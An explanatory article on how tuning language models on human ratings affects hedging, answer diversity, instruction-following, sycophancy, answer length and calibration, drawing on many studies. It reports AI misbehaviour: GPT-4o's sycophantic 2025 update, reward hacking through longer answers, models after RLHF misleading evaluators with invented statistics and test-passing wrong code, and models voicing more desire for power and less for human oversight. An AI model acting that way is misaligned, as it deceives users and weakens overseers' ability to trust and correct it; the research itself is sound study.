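# Hedging and repeated answers in assistants tuned on human ratings, and the tradeoff with instruction-following

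## What is tuning for rater approval, and what are the two complaints about it?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word is in a piece of text. It writes by picking a word according to those estimates, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model only to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result, called a base model, is a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. The researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, presumably because writing prompts on the internet tend to come in lists.

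Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. A large part of it is tuning for rater approval, in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they choose. Critics have two complaints about the resulting assistants: they hedge so much that plain answers are hard to find, and they repeat a single answer where a base model would give many different ones. It is odd that people make both complaints about the same models, since the first is about too much doubt and the second about too little.

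### From base model to assistant

To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the answers for roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next came the ratings. For a set of about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several answers at a time, between four and nine. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, an estimate of how much a rater would like the answer. The number means something only next to another number. If two answers A and B to the same prompt score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is

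$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The preferences the reward model learns this way are rather imprecise. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost.

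Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. With nothing to hold it back, the model would drift towards any trick that the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who devised this measure of the gap between distributions.) For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximises the average of

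$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If an answer had a 5% chance after supervised fine-tuning and has a 50% chance now, the ratio is ten, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and the penalty is about $2.3\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ penalizes such shifts more, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

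Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result with fewer steps. It uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

All of these methods optimise for approval, which is different from correctness. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point in August 2024 when he called the reward model "just a vibe check". It scores what raters tend to like, as a proxy for whether the answer solves the problem, and a model trained against it for too long learns to score well without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the proxy where possible by basing the reward on a program's check of the answer, such as comparing it with the known result of a maths problem or running code through a set of tests.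 But Karpathy also asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or answering a slightly ambiguous question. Much of what people ask an assistant is like that, and the reward for those tasks still has to be based on someone's taste.

### The complaint about hedging

The first complaint is about too many hedges, which are phrases that mark doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". In OpenAI's own paper, Ouyang and colleagues list among InstructGPT's simple mistakes that it "can overly hedge". Their example is the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer begins with the claim that there is "no way to accurately predict" this because too many unpredictable factors are involved, and then lists some of them, such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. The likely outcomes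 come only at the end, and range from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to "completely obliterating it". Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would probably explode.

GPT-3's answer to the same question was worse. It described a pumpkin as a strong magnet that the cannonball will bounce off. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-3 wasn't given the kind of prompt a base model needs to answer questions well. Still, tuning here replaced confident nonsense with a roughly correct but heavily qualified answer.

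The authors suspected that their own instructions were part of the cause. They had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit the limits of what one knows. The contractors may then have tended to favour hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned the same preference. This explanation is plausible, but the authors did not train a second model on ratings from contractors with different instructions. They picked the pumpkin prompt because it shows the fault, and they give no figure for how often the model hedged. They thought that collecting data aimed at the fault could reduce it dramatically.

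Another example shows how far the hedging could go. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said that there is no clear answer but there are many theories. It cited unnamed experts on the mental and physical benefits, and ended by leaving each individual to decide why eating socks matters to them. Ouyang and colleagues class this as a failure to notice a false premise. The response also equivocates, which a reader might reasonably find more irritating.

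In 2023 a poster on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, complained of ChatGPT "being RLHFed into corporate mealy-mouthedness".

### The complaint about single answers

The second complaint is that post-training removes much of a model's output diversity, which is how much its answers to the same prompt differ over many runs. The answers can differ because a language model picks its words partly by chance. A large loss of diversity is called mode collapse, a term researchers borrowed from an older kind of image generator. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated web essay, lists the symptoms: chatbot prose with a recognisable house style, models that write only rhyming poems, and "random" numbers that are far from random.

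The essay also suggests why the loss of variety gets less attention than it might. Tuning often improves the default answer, and the loss shows only across a large collection of outputs. A reader can see what is wrong with the pumpkin answer after reading it once, but a stock answer looks fine until the reader has seen it many times.

Both complaints appear in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. Janus repeatedly asked "Are bugs real?" of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions (though not, as Janus later learned, by RLHF). The answers were nearly identical, and they kept saying that the question has no single answer. The model often gave the next word a probability above 99%. Several answers ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real, much as the answer about socks did. The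 resemblance may come from shared training data, since OpenAI has said that it trained its deployed InstructGPT models on the same human feedback data as the models in its paper.

The example is weaker than the post makes it look. A reader who ran the bare question found that the model began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "Bugs are real" another 12%. The reply that there is no simple answer had a probability of about 36%, which a second reader confirmed. That is high for a question about whether insects exist, but the model didn't always equivocate. When the first reader added a request for a clear, concise answer, the model answered straightforwardly more than 95% of the time.

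Another reply under the post made both complaints in one sentence, comparing the tuned model to a clerk who is good at following instructions but "brainwashed into mealymouthedness and dullness", and who, when not equivocating, is "hopelessly closed-minded and fixated on a single answer". The reply describes the two faults as occurring at different times, but they occur together in the answers about bugs, where the model keeps giving the same equivocal answer.

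### Where a model's uncertainty can show

A model can express doubt and still give the same answer every time, because its uncertainty can appear in more than one place. It can appear in the spread of repeated answers, which is visible only if someone runs the prompt many times. It can appear in the wording of a single answer, as a hedge such as "Probably, yes", which still answers the question. It can also appear in whether the model takes a position at all. A non-committal answer avoids taking one by refusing, surveying views or staying vague, and it needs no hedges to do this, as in "Some economists think the tax would help and others think it would do harm."

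If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and is asked many times whether it is true, it could answer "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, or it could answer "probably" every time. A reply under *Mysteries of mode collapse* argues that the developers of a model like text-davinci-002 intend the second behavior, because the model's job is to do what the user asked as well as it can, and sampling from the range of possible answers is not a good way to do that.

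Some arithmetic supports the reply. Imagine many such claims, of which 80% are true. A model that mixes its answers, saying "yes" 80% of the time, is right when it says "yes" to a true claim or "no" to a false one, which happens in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of cases. A model that always said "yes" would be right in 80%. Worse, the user of the mixing model normally reads a single flat "yes" or "no" and can't tell that there was any doubt, whereas "probably" would show it.

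A model that says "probably" every time both hedges and repeats itself, so a critic could make both complaints about it. Both would come from one design choice, which is to express uncertainty in the wording of each answer instead of by varying the answers. The table compares this approach with some other ways of answering.

| Answers to the 80% claim over many runs | Do the runs differ? | Does the wording show doubt? | Does the model take a position? |
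|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in 80%, "no" in 20% | Yes | No | Yes, though not always the same one |
| "Probably" every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" every time | No | No | Yes |
| "People disagree about this" every time | No | No | No |

The same reply concedes that text-davinci-002 was probably not competent enough to manage the second row and would end up in the third, where neither the variety of answers nor the wording shows the uncertainty. So a drop in output diversity is harmless for factual questions only if the wording expresses the uncertainty that varied answers used to show. That depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

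The InstructGPT paper contains a hint that a model's wording can be hedged even when its underlying probabilities are more certain. To test for social bias, Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype, and measured how evenly each model split its probability between the two. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's split became more lopsided, and they remarked that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs whether or not these were stereotypical. The test is narrow, and very different from the cannonball and pumpkin question on which InstructGPT hedged.

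The defence of "probably" also applies only to questions that have a right answer. A request for a random number between 0 and 100 has no right answer to be unsure about. Text-davinci-002 usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, and hedging would not make those repeated answers more useful. The defence already includes an exception for users who want to pick a favourite from several drafts, because they need the drafts to differ.

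Writing long answers may make a model's answers less varied, for a reason largely unrelated to doubt. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) argues that a model can write a long, coherent answer only if it can largely predict its own later words when it starts, whereas a model that only predicts text has to preserve all the uncertainty in real documents. The paper calls this trade-off likely inevitable and more than a by-product of RLHF. If that is right, any assistant will lose some variety, whatever raters think of hedging.

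## Which traits does this tuning strengthen, and which does it weaken?

Developers train models on human ratings because it makes them far more useful, but hedging and repetition are side effects. To judge the training fairly, it helps to know how large the benefit is and what else changes.

To measure the overall effect of post-training, an experiment has to compare the assistant with its base model. Many experiments start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, or compare two versions of a finished assistant, so they measure only the effect of later training or the difference between the two versions.

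### The gain in following instructions

The InstructGPT experiments of 2022 compared tuned models with their base model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They tested the tuned models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. For comparison, they ran GPT-3 both with the bare prompt and with a prefix of instructions and examples that helps a base model answer questions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing prefixes, and the team used the one that scored best.

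Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to bare GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to prompted GPT-3's in 71%. The second comparison is fairer because a bare base model often continues a request instead of answering it. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

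The raters' more specific judgements suggest that they were responding to more than a pleasant manner. InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks like summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

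That exception may matter, because *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) found that truthfulness fell in small models generally. The study tuned four open base models, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset by Anthropic, another AI developer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, and supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall. Besides model size, the two studies differ in their tests and tuning data. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and general preference data, while OpenAI had people judge written answers and gave its own raters detailed instructions. The models in the 2025 paper are from 2023, so neither result is much evidence about current assistants.

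The effect on toxicity depended on the prompt. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. One would expect this from a model that has become better at following instructions, whether they ask for respectful or toxic text. OpenAI had also asked its raters to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, even if a request might be harmful. Li and colleagues found almost no net change in toxicity in their own models. By 2025 OpenAI was also scoring answers for safety during training (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), so the 2022 result for requested toxicity is a poor guide to its later models.

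### How much the base model could already do

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second). With less than 2% extra computation, the tuning is unlikely to have taught the model a broad new skill.

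Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, looked for the least training that would make a model follow instructions. They fine-tuned two open base models of 7 billion parameters on 1,030 example answers, such as recipes and travel plans, with the instructions removed. A language model judged each model's answers against those of a model trained on the same examples with the instructions included. The answer-only models won about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models without this tuning won between 2% and 5%.

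The researchers then tried training data even less suited to teaching instruction-following. A model trained only on poems still produced recipes and biographies on request, and won 23% of comparisons. Training on school maths problems did about as well or better, but training on chess games didn't work.

Hewitt and his colleagues also wrote three rules, which required no training, and combined them with the base model by multiplying the two sets of next-word probabilities. The rules gradually raise the chance of ending the answer, penalise words the answer has already used, and change the probability of 15 words and symbols throughout. The combination won 24% of comparisons. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt explains that the third rule makes "I" and "should" less likely because the base model tends to use them to hedge unnecessarily. So at least some needless hedging is already present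 in the base model before it is tuned on human ratings.

A further test suggests why so little training is enough. Given an instruction, one base model assigned a higher probability to the matching answer than to a good answer to a different instruction in 80% of cases, and the other did so in 75%. The instruction-tuned versions did no better. The base models already connect requests with suitable answers, but they give other kinds of text, such as another request, a higher probability than any answer.

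These experiments show that basic instruction-following was mostly latent. They don't show that training on ratings adds nothing, because they used a model trained on 1,030 examples, without preference training, as the comparison. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred models trained with RLHF to models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. This is an example of an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as intended. The team worried that a high alignment tax would tempt developers to use capable models without such training.

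Their remedy was to keep some of the original task in the training. While RLHF raised the reward, the model also went on learning to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. This adds a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\times\,\text{average of }\log\pi(z).$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the original training data, $\pi(z)$ is the probability the model assigns to it, and $\gamma$ sets how much that probability counts toward the score. A model that gets worse at predicting normal text now scores lower.

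The extra term reduced the performance drops on every test, and the tuned model outperformed GPT-3 on a test of choosing plausible endings. It still did worse than GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. Raising the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ worked less well because the reward fell significantly and performance on the two reading tests never fully recovered.

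This matters for hedging and repetition too. The tax appeared by default, but most of it turned out to be avoidable. Someone looking only at the first version of the model could have wrongly concluded that a model couldn't follow instructions without it. However, the measurements come from one family of models in 2022, and the size of the tax in a current model could be quite different.

### Agreement with the user

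Sycophancy is the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or good judgement. Its most public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

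OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. The episode shows how a change of reward can affect an assistant, but not how either version compared with the base model.

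Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward has this effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees with it $\delta$ points higher than every answer that corrects it. If $p$ is the chance that the model agrees, then in this simple case ideal RLHF changes the odds by a fixed factor:

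$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\times e^{\delta/\lambda}.$$

If a model agrees 20% of the time, the reward gap $\delta$ in favor of agreeing is 0.5, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.5, training raises agreement to about 40%. With $\lambda$ halved, training raises it to about 65%. If the reward model scores corrections higher, $\delta$ is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. A model that almost never agreed before training barely changes, rising from 0.1% to only 0.7% even with the halved $\lambda$.

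Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score sycophantic answers higher than corrections. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. An RLHF model was also more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned version, but this again isn't a comparison with the base model.

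Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

Ratings may still be a secondary cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. The table gives the range across the three models. On the opinion test, 50% would mean that a model sides with the user as often as against them.

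| Sycophancy test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after a rebuttal | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the increase in the bottom two rows came earlier. Part of the advice score measures whether a model avoids giving direct guidance, which resembles the hedging people complain about. That part rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models. The largest late rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points for the model OLMo 3, came from a final stage of RLVR, which rewards answers that a program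 can check.

Human preferences may still contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that leading assistants wrote much of the example data for supervised fine-tuning. Those assistants had themselves gone through preference training, so they could have passed on a habit of agreeing with users. The researchers also found that the preferred answers in the preference data looked more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity.

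*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement over where sycophancy originates by separating two behaviours. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and sometimes they objected after the model answered.

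The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer and how much a user's claim weakened that preference, both as differences in log-probability. If a model prefers its answer by 1 point and the claim weakens that preference by 2, the answer changes. If it prefers its answer by 5 points and the claim weakens that preference by 3, the answer stays the same, even though the claim had more influence. Post-training made the models' initial preference two to twenty times as large. A tuned model can therefore change its answer less often even if the user's claim influences it at least as much as before.

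Every base model gave weight to claims placed before the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly preserved this difference. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after answering, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, including answers it had strongly preferred. Supervised fine-tuning alone had this effect. Later stages increased it in one family of models, while preference training reduced it in another.

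This seems to contradict the top row of the earlier table, where base models readily gave up correct answers. But the rebuttals in that test escalated to include justifications and citations for the wrong answer, and base models often wrote malformed text in conversation. A model that keeps its answer after a bare objection could still change it when the objection includes a made-up citation. The tests by Yao and colleagues have tighter controls, but they measure only the letter of the model's answer. Neither group tested models that reason at length before answering.

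Research on the models' internal workings also suggests that agreeing with a user's opinion and backing down when asked "Are you sure?" are separate behaviours. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In a tuned Llama model, a few heads carried the user's stated opinion forward several layers before the model settled on an answer. Disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy when no opinion was present. The effect of asking "Are you sure?" depended on different heads, which suppressed the original answer. Chen and colleagues examined only tuned models, so they can't say which of these heads post-training changed.

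Some apparent changes in a model's values may also be sycophancy. Li and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, and tuning raised the share of "yes" answers from under 40% to over 80%. They suggest that sycophancy caused the increase. They also report that tuning improved moral judgement, but their test asks whether an action is against human morality, and every action in it is wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer. A model that said "yes" more often after tuning would look both more prejudiced and more ethical.

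### Longer answers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes length as the feature that models most commonly exploit to get a higher reward. Raters tend to score longer answers higher, the reward model learns this pattern, and RLHF then produces longer answers whether or not they are better.

According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. This casts some doubt on preference rates such as InstructGPT's, since raters may prefer an answer only because it is long. But a preference for length can't easily explain why InstructGPT kept to word limits better or made up fewer facts.

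This tuning still lengthens the answers of recent models when nothing counteracts it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard RLHF doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model that was already a capable assistant, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reward that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77 to 93.

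Some developers have since overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a longer correct one. Whether tuning now lengthens answers depends on the reward model. None of these length results compares an assistant directly with its base model.

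### Persuasiveness without accuracy

If raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, training for their approval could produce wrong answers that are harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote programs. The models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on each task, so the experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

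For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which imitates how people check code in a hurry. After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

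Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF in all three experiments, but the answers were barely more correct.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

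After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, an evaluator cited statistics the model had made up as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests the students wrote. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the programs from the RLHF model.

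When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the imperfect reward was responsible. The time limits probably enlarged the effect, and the experiments covered only two tasks and small models. They show that ordinary RLHF can make errors harder to spot, but not how often this happens in a 2026 assistant. GPT-4o's failed 2025 update is a looser parallel, since users' approval was also a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

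### Stated opinions

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that tuning strengthened the opinions that models state, contrary to what critics who find assistants evasive might expect. They had language models write large sets of questions about politics, religion, ethics and an AI's own wishes, then compared the answers of Anthropic base models with those of models after different amounts of RLHF. The models had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

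Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* reports that RLHF made the models more willing to endorse nearly every opinion except some of the most offensive. They became both more liberal and more conservative, and both more Christian and more atheist, with a net shift to the left. They also expressed more desire for power and less for human oversight, but less desire to copy themselves.

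The training rewarded helpfulness and left out the usual training against harmful answers, so a finished product might have answered differently. A critic quoted in Astral Codex Ten also objects that these answers belong to an "Assistant" character, which a language model can play without having such tendencies in general. This is a fair objection to treating the answers as the model's real wishes, but it matters less for predicting what the assistant will say, since the assistant is the character people talk to.

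Perez and colleagues also tested sycophancy with questions in which a made-up user first described their politics. Larger models agreed with the user more, but RLHF made little difference. When Yang and colleagues reused these questions in 2026, preference training again added little, but the finished assistants sided with the user far more often than their base models did, mainly because of earlier training stages. The 2026 tests measured agreement with users but not the models' own stated opinions and wishes, so the findings about those still come from the 2022 models.

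### How the evidence compares

The table leaves out calibration, hedging and output diversity, which also change with tuning and need closer examination.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Compared with the base model? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Large increase | Yes | Strong, though much of the ability was latent |
| Truthfulness | Up in InstructGPT, down in small open models | Yes | Mixed; models from 2023 or earlier |
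| Toxicity | Down when the prompt asks for respect, up when it asks for toxicity, otherwise little change | Yes | Moderate; models from 2023 or earlier |
| Other abilities (the alignment tax) | Down by default, mostly restored by mixing in original training text | Yes | Moderate; one family of models from 2022 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | Up, mostly before preference training | Yes | Fairly strong for recent small open models, unknown for the largest |
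| Giving up an answer after a bare objection | Up | Yes | Moderate; small open models and short exchanges |
| Answer length | Up unless the reward corrects for it | No, with already tuned models | Strong |
| Persuasiveness of wrong answers | Up | No, with models after SFT | Moderate; one careful study of small models |
| Stated opinions and wishes | Stronger in most directions | Yes | Limited; one study from 2022 with unusual training |

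## Do tuned assistants express too much doubt or too little?

The complaint that tuned assistants hedge too much is easiest to test on questions with known answers, where one can check each hedge against the facts. Doubt helps a reader when the answer is wrong and mostly gets in the way when it is right. On these questions, the measurements mostly contradict the complaint. Assistants rarely express doubt unprompted, and their wrong answers usually sound much like their right ones.

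### How often assistants hedge

In 2023 researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The questions came from MMLU, an exam-style test that covers 57 subjects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted the hedges in the answers, and also the opposite kind of phrase, expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". When the researchers simply posed the question, the assistants almost never used either. (The paper puts the share of answers with any such phrase at 5% in its text and 0% in a table.)

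Most of the study's 49 prompts asked the model to indicate how certain it was, and about 65% of the answers to those prompts did so. Six of the nine models used expressions of certainty more often than hedges. Answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for blind guessing among four options.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. They tested three versions of GPT-3: the base model, text-davinci-002, which they class as supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. They also compared the Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. The base models and text-davinci-002 produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the models with RLHF did the opposite. The result for text-davinci-002 is consistent with its repeated equivocation about whether bugs are real. The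 researchers attribute the reversal to raters' bias against hedges. However, their counts come from prompts that asked for a level of certainty. The counts also don't account for how often each version was right, and a weaker model has reason to express more doubt.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test on newer models, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with 7,494 questions in each of five languages. They showed each model ten example answers, half of them confident and half doubtful, and asked for answers in the same style. GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time, down from 47% in the earlier test. Much of that improvement comes from knowing more, because GPT-4o got only about 22% of such questions wrong overall. Its most strongly worded answers were therefore only a little less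 likely to be wrong than its answers in general. The smaller Llama model's strongly worded answers were wrong 49% of the time, and its accuracy was about the same whatever words it used.

In both studies, the models had to be asked to hedge. Ordinary users mostly see only the hedges a model gives unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured these in *Wrong with Confidence*, using five open models, all more recent than GPT-4o. They asked 142 factual questions in a clear form and again with a key detail missing, without asking the models how sure they were. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

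The researchers classed 75.3% of the wrong answers as unhedged. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Almost all the unhedged errors fell in that middle category, so the figure includes answers with mild qualifiers as well as flat statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely".

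The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of wrong answers) than when they were right (11.1% of right answers). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, against 40% for unhedged ones. But most wrong answers had no hedge, so the wording was a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Its AUROC was 56%, which means that if someone took one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more doubtfully worded one was wrong, they would be correct 56% of the time, tossing a coin when the wording was equally doubtful. An AUROC of 50% would mean that the wording is useless for telling right from wrong.

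The questions with a missing detail are a harder test because a model has to guess what the user meant to answer them. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the clear questions, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often in both cases. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

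The study has some weaknesses. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged hedging. They also kept step-by-step reasoning to the minimum the settings allowed. The two raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first, then agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the pattern tuning produced. The 2023 comparison is still the best evidence on that question among these studies.

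Hedges can track accuracy fairly well when a system's answers include a separate claim about what the model knows. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested such a system, which introduces the claim with "as far as I know". With a Qwen model writing the answers, these claims were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote something like "I am confident", 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". The order was the same with a Llama model. But 67% of the Qwen model's claims had no such wording, and those were right only 58.7% of the time.

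### What readers make of a plain answer

A missing hedge can do harm if readers rely on plain answers, and in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, they did. Twenty-five participants played a game about the capitals of little-known countries. They saw each question with the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those with emphatic ones.

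This makes the unhedged errors in *Wrong with Confidence* more worrying, because readers can take a model to be certain even when it doesn't write "definitely". However, the participants never saw an actual answer, so they had only the wording to go on. A reader who knows something about the subject could also use that knowledge.

In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each. This time they saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether it was right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing.

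| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the first 20 answers confident but wrong, then accurate | 76% | 86% |
| Five of the first 20 answers hedged but right, then accurate | 66% | 98% |

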